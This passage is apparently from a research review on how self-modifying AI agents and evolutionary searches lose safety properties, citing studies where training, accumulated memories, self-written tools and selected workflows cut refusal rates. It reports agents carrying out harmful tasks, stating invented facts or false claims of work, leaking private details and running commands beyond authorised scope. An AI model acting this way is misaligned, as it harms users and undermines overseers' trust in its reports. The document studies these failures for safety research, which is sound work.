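If three answers earn 1 and one earns 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The three good answers get +0.58 each and the bad one gets −1.73. This calculation doesn't depend on how the model would respond to a request for malware.

Liu and colleagues tested refusal on 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Refused before training | Refused after 500 steps of EVOL-RL |
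|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero produced a similar decline. With 520 requests, the standard error near 70% is about two points, so test noise can't explain losses of 23 to 29 points. (The paper also gives exactly 69.85% for a larger Gemma model, the same figure as for Qwen3-4B, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

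Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, when the models dropped 15 to 20 points. They then levelled off. Liu and colleagues warn that longer training would probably erode safety further. It did in a run of 5,000 steps, but far more slowly.

| Steps of training, Gemma-2-2B | Refusal rate | Average loss per 100 steps since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | |
| 500 | 75.4% | 4.7 points |
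| 5,000 | 61.2% | 0.3 points |

At the early rate, the model would have stopped refusing altogether after about 2,100 steps. The paper doesn't name the training method used for the long run, so the two later rows may come from different methods, but the slowdown is too large to depend much on the method.

These experiments are some of the best available evidence on whether small losses compound at a constant rate, as in the warning that 1% per generation becomes 40% after 50 generations. If a search made each child by training its parent for 20 steps, the first ten generations would lose 1.5 to 2 points each, more than the warning assumes, and later generations would lose much less. This pattern would hold only if the search kept training on the same kind of task. Each new kind of task might start another period of rapid loss, which these experiments don't test.

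### Why harmless training data can damage refusal

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, set out and then dispute a mathematical argument that training a model on mathematics problems should not affect its refusal of harmful requests. One might expect no effect because the problems contain no instructions to help with crimes.

A model with n weights is a point in a space of n dimensions, and training moves the point. The model's responses to safety prompts change quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others. For small movements, the loss of safety is approximately

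loss = ½ (λ₁m₁² + λ₂m₂² + … + λₙmₙ²)

Here mᵢ is how far the model moves in direction i, and λᵢ is how sensitive its safety responses are to movement in that direction. The λs and their directions come from the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how a model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights.

Springer and colleagues' null model treats harmless training as a step of length η in a random direction. Such a step spreads itself evenly over all n directions, so each mᵢ² averages η²/n, and

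expected loss = (η² / 2n) × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Suppose a model has a billion weights, and its safety depends equally on 100 directions in weight space and not at all on the others. A random step then causes, on average, a ten-millionth of the loss of safety that a step of the same length along one of the 100 would cause, because almost every random step lies almost entirely in directions that don't affect safety.

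There is good evidence that safety depends on a small part of a model. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had little effect. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they separated a model's internal activity into many features and identified fewer than 2% of them as driving refusal. Switching these off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. Since the model still refused many requests, refusal does not depend entirely on those features.

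The null model predicts almost no damage, but real training does a lot of damage. Springer and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Training moves in whichever direction improves the task score fastest, rather than at random. The directions that matter for safety also change as the model changes.

If the fastest improvement happens to lie partly along a sensitive direction, damage starts at once. Springer and colleagues are more interested in tasks where training starts out at right angles to every sensitive direction and then curves towards them. A toy model with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Both start at zero, and safety depends only on y. The task score is

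score = x(1 + y)

While x is zero, changing y does nothing for the score, so training moves only x. Once x is positive, raising y helps too, and training starts to move it. If each weight changes at a rate equal to its effect on the score, then x is about t after a short time t, and y is about t²/2. The safety loss is therefore

½λy² ≈ λt⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the score were x + y instead, y would grow from the start and the loss would be ½λt², so doubling the time would multiply it by only four.

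Springer and colleagues prove more generally that the decline in safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time if three conditions hold: safety is concentrated in a few directions, training starts almost at right angles to them, and the curvature of the task's loss bends training towards them. A defence that checks only the starting direction of an update would miss this decline, as would one that blocks a fixed set of sensitive directions if those directions rotate as the model changes.

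The damage is inevitable only where the three conditions hold, although the paper describes it as structurally inevitable. The bending is the crucial condition, but the paper doesn't measure it because the calculation takes too much computation for models of this size. The main version of the theory also assumes that the original model's safety behaviour is perfect, so it counts any change in that behaviour as a loss and can't describe a modification that makes a model safer.

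The timing doesn't clearly support the fourth-power law either. A fourth-power curve starts almost flat and then steepens, but Liu and colleagues' curves fall fastest early on and then flatten. The law applies only to the beginning of training, so the fall could still follow a brief flat stretch. But Springer and colleagues themselves cite a case where refusal dropped sharply within five training steps, which looks more like training that moves the model in a sensitive direction from the start.

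Their own experiments tested a simpler claim, that the damage depends on how far the weights move in sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model by putting the actual change in its weights into the loss formula above. When training could change all the weights, the score separated most of the datasets that did serious damage from those that did less, but it missed one selection of ordinary instructions that proved harmful. When training could change only a small set of added weights, the score no longer tracked harm clearly. Calculating the score also requires the finished weights, so a search could use it to screen children but not to decide which modification to try.

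### What the geometry implies for merging

Merging, unlike training, moves a model to a point between its parents. If both parents descend from the same safe model and haven't moved far from it, the loss formula predicts the effect of merging. A simple example has a single sensitive direction with λ = 1.

| Parent A's movement | Parent B's movement | Parents' losses | Merged model's movement | Merged model's loss |
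|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 |

The merged model never loses more safety than its parents do on average, because the loss grows with the square of the distance moved and averaging evens out extreme movements. It can still be less safe than its safer parent, as in the top row. A search that merges a damaged but capable model with several undamaged ones would spread a diluted form of the damage to all the children.

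This result is deduced from an approximation rather than measured on merged models, and it is least reliable in the cases where a search is most likely to go wrong. The formula holds only near one model, so it doesn't apply halfway between parents from different developers, which share no safe ancestor and learned to refuse separately. Parents that have trained for a long time since they separated may also have moved too far apart for the formula to hold. In these cases the merged model could be less safe than either parent.

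### Memory that favours action

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Many agents keep notes on past tasks and retrieve the relevant ones for new tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up such notes from harmless tasks only, then gave the agents harmful tasks. They tested seven language models on two sets of web tasks and one set of simulated household tasks.

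When agents used notes collected in advance, the rate at which they carried out harmful tasks rose by 1.8 to 14 points in all 21 combinations of model and test. Any one of the smaller increases could be due to chance, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce 21 increases and no decreases. When agents instead added notes as they worked, the rate rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level.

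A retrieved note also makes the prompt longer, which can itself change a model's behaviour. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and padded the system instructions to the same length. The table shows how often each agent carried out harmful web tasks.

| Model | No notes | With notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
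| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

On the household tasks, the notes raised the rate for all five models by 2.6 to 8.9 points. The longer instructions changed it by −3.3 to +2.2 points, so most of the increase comes from the content of the notes.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that notes from harmless tasks describe how to finish things. Imagine a household agent whose notes say that to heat something, it should open the microwave, put the object inside and switch it on. This works for soup, but if someone later asks the agent to heat a can of hairspray, the same note gives it a plan and no reason to stop. An agent that has done only harmless tasks has never had a reason to refuse, so its notes contain no examples of refusing. The more notes GPT-4o retrieved at a time, the more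 often it acted unsafely.

The researchers read cases where adding notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and sorted them by cause. Usually the notes encouraged the agent to act, either through a general routine, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or through a step that is dangerous in some settings, such as lighting a flame. But sometimes the agent had already been trying to carry out the harmful task and failing, and the notes merely taught it the correct output format, which made it more competent without changing its willingness to do harm. This explained up to 17% of the cases on web tasks and between 18% and 39% on household tasks.

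Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, writing down strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. When the researchers told it to treat its memories as references and decide independently, it refused 66.9%.

An agent's memory can also make its behaviour worse suddenly. Shao and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated customer-service job after every ten rounds of conversation. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun treating refunds as the way to get high ratings. Each test used only ten queries, so the exact size of the collapse is uncertain. Even so, researchers can use the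 logs to identify a specific probable cause, which they can't do when a model's weights erode gradually.

For a search, memory and weights differ mainly in how easily someone can undo the damage. Replacing the notes with ordinary instructions brought Zhao and colleagues' agents back close to their original behaviour, because the underlying model had not changed. Someone who finds a harmful note in a lineage can delete it from every descendant that carries a copy. The effects of 500 training steps cannot be deleted this way without going back to an earlier model.

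### Updates to instructions, tools and workflows

Agents can also rewrite their own instructions and build tools for later use. In SEABench, Das and colleagues study this in a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. An agent first works through five ordinary tasks and may update either its instructions, its memory or its tools in response to feedback. They then turn off updating and give the agent five new tasks, each of which it could complete safely. A paired agent that never updated itself does the same five new tasks.

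The tests covered three language models with each of the three kinds of update, in 720 pairs of runs. The agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their counterparts. They failed on safety in 43.9% of the runs, while their counterparts had no safety failures.

The zero results from the design, because the stress-test pipeline searched for tasks that only the updated agent failed. The pipeline also discarded updates that weren't relevant to the safety problem under study, so the 43.9% reflects selection as well as modification. For both reasons, it isn't a base rate for assistants that update themselves in normal use.

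The pipeline tried many versions of each task before settling on one. Counting all of these versions gives a fairer comparison.

| | Agent without updates was safe | Agent without updates failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Updated agent was safe** | 2,088 | 242 |
| **Updated agent failed** | 514 | 591 |

Only the updated agent failed on 514 task versions, and only its counterpart failed on 242. Overall, the updated agents failed on 32.2% of the versions and their counterparts on 24.3%. These are not base rates, because the pipeline rewrote tasks to find failures by the updated agent. Successive versions of a task also resemble one another, so the very small p-values that Das and colleagues report probably overstate the certainty.

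The 242 matter as much as the 514 for a search. If every update made agents a little less safe, there would be few versions on which only the unmodified agent failed. Some of the 242 and some of the 514 will be due to chance, because these agents behave differently from one run to the next. But if the updates improved safety in some cases and reduced it in others, they created the variation that selection needs, and a search could find safer variants as well as less safe ones.

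Safety failures were most common when agents could change their tools, occurring in 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that should have removed private details by default but did so only if asked. Each later use would leave them in unless the agent remembered to ask. Such failures can occur without anyone putting anything harmful into the system. Chen and colleagues describe the general pattern as legitimate information or code becoming unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than its original purpose justified.

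Safety can decline without any gain in capability. When Kimi K2.5 could update its tools, it completed 12.5 percentage points fewer tasks than its counterpart and had safety failures that the counterpart didn't. Selection on completion rate would tend to remove updates like these.

Shao and colleagues also examined tools, using 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it in a second task where a security flaw would matter. Across eight language models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool had a flaw, and sometimes the agent left out a necessary check when using a sound tool. The experiment did not compare these results with those of an agent that solved the second task from scratch, so it does not show that making tools lowered the agent's safety.

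Their workflow experiment does compare safety before and after modification, but the modification included selection. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds revising how an agent combined its calls to a language model. When the researchers tested the version that scored best on coding, the refusal rate had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions and had a further step choose among them. That step tended to choose detailed solutions, including detailed harmful ones.

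This is a real case of a problem that the Darwin Gödel Machine's design could have, in which an agent that makes several attempts refuses only if all of them are refusals. If the three attempts were independent and each had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because they ran the model at a setting that makes repeated attempts very similar. Instructing the agent to pay attention to safety when choosing among the attempts raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

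### Modifications that left safety intact

Some updates do no measurable harm. The clearest cases are in Springer and colleagues' results, although they write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. They rated responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. They used both ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

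| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

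The damage depended on the combination of model, data and method. The same kind of mathematics data that raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63 left Llama's at 1.10. The training method alone doesn't explain this difference, because LoRA did not protect Qwen. LoRA could also damage Llama, whose score rose to 4.89 after training on harmful examples. The same search could therefore remove most of the refusal training from one starting model and very little from another.

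However, the table doesn't show whether training on 100 mathematics problems made Llama any better at mathematics. An update that teaches a model nothing new probably wouldn't change its safety, and a search that selects for capability wouldn't favor the updated model.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) goes further and concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves reasoning without degrading safety, under what it calls plausible assumptions. In this kind of training, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. If the result held generally, a search could use such training freely.

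This is hard to reconcile with the results for Absolute Zero, which also rewards a model for matching a known answer but reduced safety in experiments by Shao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Checkable rewards therefore can't be enough on their own to preserve safety. One difference between the methods is that a model in Absolute Zero invents its own tasks, and so affects what it trains on, whereas ordinary training uses problems that people have chosen. Testing whether this explains the disagreement would take a direct comparison with the same starting model, number of steps and safety test.

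A modification can also leave safety largely intact if it includes examples of refusing. Zhao and colleagues gave some agents notes from harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. When the notes recorded refusals, the rate of harmful actions rose much less, even if other notes recorded harmful tasks the agent had carried out. But the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse. In a search that scores only task completion, these safer agents would tend to lose to the others.

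The fine-tuning experiments on checkable tasks described earlier also had mixed results, with some models ending up safer than their parents. Across all this evidence, modification lowers safety more often than it raises it, but the effect varies widely between starting models. Neither harmless training data nor a reward that a program can check guarantees that a child model will be safe.

### Refusal is only one of the properties at stake

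Most of the figures here count refusals, but harm does not always change by the same amount as the refusal rate. In Shao and colleagues' coding agent, refusals fell by 45 points, while successful harmful outputs rose by only 20, from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25 points are cases where the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code. A search for capability might improve the agent's programming enough for it to produce working code in more of these cases, which would increase harm without lowering the refusal rate further.

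The experiments provide less evidence about other safety properties. The computer-operating agent lost both its refusals and its caution about phishing links, which suggests that one round of training can damage several properties. In SEABench, weakened safeguards, carrying information or permissions into the wrong setting, and stating invented facts each had a failure rate of 45.0%, and breaches of privacy had a rate of 40.6%. These similar rates don't show that the properties decline together, because the pipeline searched for failures of each kind and used the same number of tests for each.

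There is the least evidence about honest reporting. The closest evidence comes from SEABench's invented facts, which include false claims that an agent has done something. None of these experiments checks whether a coding agent that says its tests passed actually ran them. An update could easily affect honest reporting, because an agent that learns from its own records of success will also learn from false ones if the feedback doesn't show they are false.

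## What keeping an archive does to safety properties

Modifying a model can make its child less safe whether or not the search keeps an archive. An archive keeps variants available for further modification even when others outscore them, which helps both safe and unsafe variants survive.

### One variant or many

The simplest greedy search keeps only its highest-scoring variant and always modifies that one. The best variant, the average variant, every variant and the deployed variant are then the same, so the four meanings of survival are equivalent. An archive keeps many variants, so the four meanings can differ. The table is a deduction from how the two kinds of search work, not a measurement.

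| A safety property survives in | Greedy search | Archive search |
|---|---|---|
| the best variant | if the winner's lineage kept it | if the winner's lineage kept it |
| the average variant | same condition | if most lineages kept it |
| every variant | same condition | only if every lineage kept it |
| the deployed variant | same condition | if the chosen variant's lineage kept it |

The first row is the same for both, so an archive gives the top scorer no special protection.

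An archive should also weaken selection, because it lets more variants become parents. If higher scorers tend to be less safe, the top scorer will on average be less safe than a parent picked at random, so an archive would slow the loss of safety. But a botched edit can damage both coding and refusal. A greedy search drops the resulting variant for its low score, while an archive keeps it and may later build on it.

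### Going back to a safe ancestor

Suppose agent A scores 45% on coding and refuses 97% of harmful requests, while its only child, B, scores 50% and refuses 60%. A greedy search would discard A, but an archive keeps it. If the search then chose between the two using the Darwin Gödel Machine's parent weights, it would pick A about 27% of the time, and A's next child would start from the agent with the 97% refusal rate.

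But the search has no record of refusals, so it would pick A based on its score and number of children. It would also keep modifying B, and a team that deploys the top scorer might well deploy a descendant of B. A, the safe ancestor, is useful only if someone measures refusal and acts on the result.

Recorded lineages also make it easier to find where a property was lost. If refusal collapsed somewhere in a lineage of 25 modifications, testing the middle ancestor shows which half contains the loss. Repeating this on the half that contains it finds the responsible modification in at most five tests, provided that the loss was sudden and the tests are reliable. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* recovered the parent of every agent in the released logs of six Darwin Gödel Machine runs, so the ancestry needed for this search is available for those runs.

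The permission experiments of Zhang, Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on going back to stored programs. After the permission rules changed, choosing by stored score gave an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 archive searches described earlier, and it gave the same 22 programs when the researchers let the searches continue to 100 edits. Ranking the stored programs by current tests instead gave a correct choice in all 48. On separate tests that the searches had never used, six of those 48 choices were unsafe, compared with 24 of the choices made by stored score.

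In another 72 searches, the researchers changed the rules after four generations and continued each search in several ways, which is close to a direct comparison of greedy and archive search.

| How the search continued | Unsafe after six more generations | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| One program, retested every generation | 0 | 72 |
| Archive, using stored results | 22 | 32 |
| Archive, retested before use | 0 | 72 |

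The archive did worse only when its results were out of date. In 123 of the 132 cases where the search with stored results ran an unsafe program, a newly written program that passed the current tests was already available.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to build on a safe ancestor. They took 42 programs that had become unsafe and gave language models six rounds to repair each. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the current program, compared with one when they went back and edited the original correct program. Two stronger editing models had almost no failures with either method, so the benefit depends on how well the editor can repair a fault.

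Going back to an earlier program also gives up some of the progress made since. Among 72 lineages that had to respect a user's consent, editing the original program left 90% safe at the end, compared with 33% for editing the latest program. But editing the original cut service costs by only 34%, compared with 62% for editing the latest, although part of the larger saving presumably came from skipping required checks.

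An ancestor that passed earlier tests may be unsafe under new rules. Of the 72 programs that had most recently passed the old permission tests, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and 15 failed in other ways. In a separate set of 24 searches, a new requirement invalidated every stored program, including the original, so there was no safe program to return to until an editor wrote a repair.

### How likely an archive is to contain an unsafe variant

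If each of 80 variants independently has a 2% chance of falling below a safety threshold, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁸⁰ = 0.80

The average number of unsafe variants is only 1.6, so the average variant can look fine while the archive as a whole fails.

Real variants aren't independent, because each inherits its parent's faults. Suppose instead that each modification has a 2% chance of breaking a safety property, and that no later modification repairs it. The chance of at least one unsafe variant is still 80%, since it depends only on whether any of the 80 modifications broke the property. The number of unsafe variants depends on the shape of the family tree.

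| Shape of the family tree | Chance of at least one unsafe variant | Average number unsafe, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 modified from the founder | 80% | 1.6 |
| Every variant has two children | 80% | 7.0 |
| A single line of 80 | 80% | 40.7 |

Faults introduced early account for much of the difference. In the tree where every variant has two children, a fault in one of the first two modifications spreads to about half the archive, while a fault in one of the last modifications affects only one variant.

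Inheritance has a different effect if the 2% is the overall share of variants that are unsafe. If an archive has 80 variants in eight branches of ten, and each branch is either wholly safe or wholly unsafe, the chance that it contains any unsafe variant drops to 15%, but it would then contain at least ten. Such clusters are easier to find. Testing ten variants picked at random would detect one unsafe branch 76% of the time, compared with 24% for two isolated unsafe variants. Testing one variant from each branch would always detect the unsafe branch.

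Failures did cluster by ancestry in the permission experiments, though those searches followed single lines of descent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues started 198 lines from 36 correct programs. After full testing began, they counted 346 occasions on which an unsafe program was in use, all in lines descended from nine of the 36. The count exaggerates the clustering, because a search with no passing candidate kept running the same failed code and added to the total each time. One editing model, Qwen3 Coder, also produced 345 of the 346 failures. An archive whose variants all come from the same editor may therefore have similar faults in branches that separated long ago.

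Capability losses can cluster as well. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked whether agents on simulated trading tasks kept a skill while they learned unrelated ones. Agents using one method, SkillOpt, forgot more than an agent that never updated itself. The extra loss averaged 0.53 points over all runs and 5.2 points in the worst tenth, so the worst tenth accounts for nearly all of the extra loss. If safety losses are distributed like this, the average loss over an archive will be a poor guide to the losses in its worst branches.

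An unsafe parent does not always lead to an unsafe deployed program. In the 72 searches with changed rules, retesting only the parents left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end. Retesting only the programs in use left none, even though the search had edited an unsafe parent 46 times. Separate tests found two of those 72 final programs unsafe. A search can therefore build on unsafe variants in its archive if someone tests their descendants, but this protects only against the faults that the tests cover.

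### Novelty as a pressure

So far, unsafe variants have survived because the search doesn't remove them, but novelty search could actively favour them. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues warn in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025) that seeking diversity can inadvertently lead the search into unsafe regions.

Suppose the behaviour descriptor records whether an agent refuses or helps with each of ten harmful requests. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and only 11 contain at least nine refusals. One of these has ten refusals, and the other ten patterns have nine. Once the search has found these 11, every new pattern it can reward is less safe. Novelty search would therefore push variants out of the safe region even if safe agents were just as capable as unsafe ones.

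The result depends on safe behaviour being rare among possible behaviours but common among the agents already found. If nearly every agent in a population cheats on its tests in the same way, novelty search favours an honest agent because it is unusual, until honesty becomes common.

A descriptor can also affect safety unintentionally. If it records which commands a coding agent runs, the search rewards agents for running commands that no earlier agent ran, some of which may be outside their authorised scope. A descriptor based on the length of the agent's code is less likely to have this effect. If a descriptor is unrelated to safety, novelty search favours neither safer nor less safe agents, so safety drifts randomly.

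These arguments are deductions, and they don't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent gains nothing by behaving differently from the others.

### Safety as a behaviour descriptor

Unlike novelty search, MAP-Elites keeps the best variant in every cell of its descriptor grid, so finding unsafe behaviour doesn't make it discard the safe behaviour it found earlier. If refusal rate is the descriptor and coding score is the fitness, the finished archive might look like this hypothetical one.

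| Refusal rate | Best coding score found |
|---|---|
| 75–100% | 48% |
| 50–75% | 55% |
| 25–50% | 57% |
| 0–25% | 58% |

The archive shows the trade-off between safety and coding score. The score drops three points from the bottom safety band to the second, and seven from the second to the top. A search that kept only its top scorer would end with the agent at 58% and no information about what a safer agent could do.

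Deploying agents from the same archive is hazardous. MAP-Elites replaces an elite only with a more capable one, so the agent in the bottom row, which refuses least, becomes steadily more capable. A team that picks the highest-scoring agent from the whole archive gets the one that refuses least.

An archive is also a risky source of parents. MAP-Elites chooses among occupied cells with equal probability. If the cells are ten equal bands of refusal rate, all occupied, and the safety threshold is 90%, nine out of ten parents would fall below the threshold on average. Some of their descendants may still reach the top band and refuse as often as the other models there when tested, but they could have other faults that the descriptor doesn't record.

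Noise makes the top band less safe than it looks. An agent that truly refuses 85% of harmful requests will reach 90% on a test of 100 requests about one time in ten. When that happens, it can replace an agent that truly refuses 95% if it codes slightly better, because only the coding score counts within a cell.

One safety score can also hide opposite changes in different kinds of behaviour. In the computer-operating agent that Shao and colleagues tested, training raised the overall rate of unsafe completions from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs. Separate descriptors would reveal such differences, but they increase the number of unsafe cells. With three safety properties and ten bands for each, the archive has 1,000 cells, and only one is in the top band for all three.

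Filling the unsafe cells does much less harm when the search is over test cases rather than models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes Rainbow Teaming, which uses quality-diversity search to collect many kinds of prompt that make a language model misbehave. The archive holds prompts and the model under test stays fixed, so the search maps the model's weaknesses without producing unsafe models. Meta's Llama 3 models went through this kind of testing.

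*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) proposes a harder benchmark for searches over agents. The designer gives MAP-Elites a list of desirable cells and a list of undesirable ones. The search must choose which elites to modify so that it finds high-scoring variants for the desirable cells without ever discovering any for the undesirable ones. The paper also suggests a version for novelty search, which must find as many new ways of driving a robot as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. Both benchmarks count harm during the search, which an inspection of the final archive would miss. Avoiding this harm is difficult because a search usually has to run a child to learn which cell it belongs to.

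### Control and creativity

Clune and Lehman, who helped to develop MAP-Elites and novelty search, ask in a paper with Ecoffet whether anyone can control such methods without losing what makes them creative. The three distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary optimisation, the reward is meant to directly express what the designer wants, but in open-ended search it is often a guess about what conditions will produce interesting results, so the designer has only indirect influence.

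The searches over coding agents select for capability more directly than this, because they score agents on the work their designers want done. Any selection for safety is entirely indirect, since the score doesn't measure it.

Ecoffet and colleagues see some value in agents pursuing aims that the search didn't reward. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, but humans came to care about justice and creativity. Agents could also develop worse aims than the search rewarded, and the paper leaves open whether evolved agents would respect human interests.

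Their historical evidence is mixed too. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused serious ecological damage and failed to solve the problem they were brought in for. Because the fox breeders selected for tameness itself, their success supports selecting directly for a safety property but gives no reason to expect one as a by-product of selecting for something else.

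The paper proposes an experiment that would suit the question of safety well. Researchers would run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. If refusal fell in nearly every copy, something systematic would be lowering it. If it rose in some and fell in others, drift would be a likelier explanation.

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. Let L(t, s) be an observer's expected error in predicting the output at time s after watching the system until time t. Their definition has two parts:

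- Novelty: for any t < s, there is a later time s* with L(t, s*) > L(t, s).
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < s, L(t′, s) < L(t, s).

An open-ended system eventually produces outputs that are harder to predict for an observer who has stopped watching it, though continued watching improves an observer's predictions. Sheth and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify such a system as permanently safe.

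That conclusion is reasonable, but the definition concerns predictability, not harm. A system that draws ever stranger pictures could satisfy both conditions without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The second condition is also somewhat encouraging, because it implies that repeated observation helps. They also say that open-ended systems are hard to trace and reproduce. An archive that records every parent makes agents easier to trace, but rerunning the same search may still produce different ones.

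Some argue that groups of open-ended agents may develop cooperative behaviour without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not carry over to longer and less constrained ones, where group dynamics can also amplify failures. They agree that open-ended methods make models more robust, as Rainbow Teaming is meant to do, but say that the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Others doubt that anyone can constrain such systems without destroying their benefits. Sheth and colleagues respond that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development.

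Advocates of open-endedness accept much of this. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) calls solving the safety problems a minimum specification for any open-ended system worth building.

### Measurements across a whole archive

No published study appears to have measured refusal, honest reporting or staying within scope for every variant in an archive produced by a capability search over AI agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracks safety over extended evolution, even for single agents. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) still treats as an open question whether a self-modifying system can preserve a safety property over many cycles without human input.

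The permission experiments come closest to testing how keeping an archive affects safety. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested safety throughout their searches and checked whether the archives contained correct alternatives. But their variants were small programs that handled permissions, and their main results describe the program chosen from each archive rather than the share of stored programs that were unsafe. They used three functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine, but an outside model wrote the edits, so the agents didn't modify themselves.

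The method Lin, Liu and colleagues used to track skills could be adapted to fill part of the gap. They saved an agent's memory and skills at six points, then tested each saved copy on tasks that could not affect later learning. Replacing those tasks with harmful requests would show how refusal changes along one lineage. For an archive, researchers would have to repeat these tests in every branch, including low-scoring ones that may never lead to a winner.

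## Making safety part of the selection

A team can build safety into the search in several ways. It can add safety to the score, creating a weighted objective. It can use a safety gate to reject variants that fail a safety test. Or it can protect the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour while training changes the rest.

The designs differ in how they treat a variant that is more capable but slightly less safe. For example, a parent might score 50% on coding and refuse 97% of harmful requests, while its child scores 54% and refuses 94%.

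| Design | What happens to the child |
|---|---|
| Weighted objective, refusals count as much as coding | beats its parent, 148 to 147 |
| Weighted objective, refusals count double | loses to its parent, 242 to 244 |
| Gate at 90% refusals | passes, then beats its parent on coding |
| Gate at 95% refusals | fails, however well it codes |
| Protection during modification | may never exist, because training holds refusals near 97% |

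A weighted objective allows a gain in coding to make up for a drop in refusals. With equal weights, a lineage that made this trade ten times would score 90% on coding and refuse 67% of harmful requests, and its combined score would have risen each time.

A gate sets a minimum safety score, but selection can still push variants down to that minimum. The gate should compare each child with the founder of its lineage, because allowing a three-point drop from parent to child could add up to a 30-point drop over ten generations.

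Protection changes which children the search produces. It shrinks the modification term in Price's equation and reduces the differences in safety that selection can act on.

### Choosing the weights

In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object to fixed weights because the outcome depends on how the designer rescales each measure and on weights chosen in advance. A poor choice can discard variants that another user would have wanted.

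Some compromises can't win under any weight. Take three variants:

| Variant | Coding | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 98% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 48% | 80% |

If the score is coding + w × refusals, C beats A only when w is below 0.44 and beats B only when w is above 0.60. No weight therefore gives C the highest score, even though neither A nor B is better than C on both measures.

Pareto selection uses no weights. One variant dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the search keeps every variant that no other dominates. It would keep A, B and C. It would also keep a variant that codes better than all of them and refuses nothing, so Pareto selection preserves the compromises but doesn't limit how unsafe a variant can be.

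MOAE improves the instructions that an agent follows on a single request, using seven complete attempts. After the first, it runs two rounds of three attempts, and each attempt targets one objective: task performance, the quality of the agent's steps, or safety. The safety score measures whether untrusted text returned by a tool influenced what the agent did. When MOAE picks the final answer, it excludes attempts that did worse than the first on task performance or safety.

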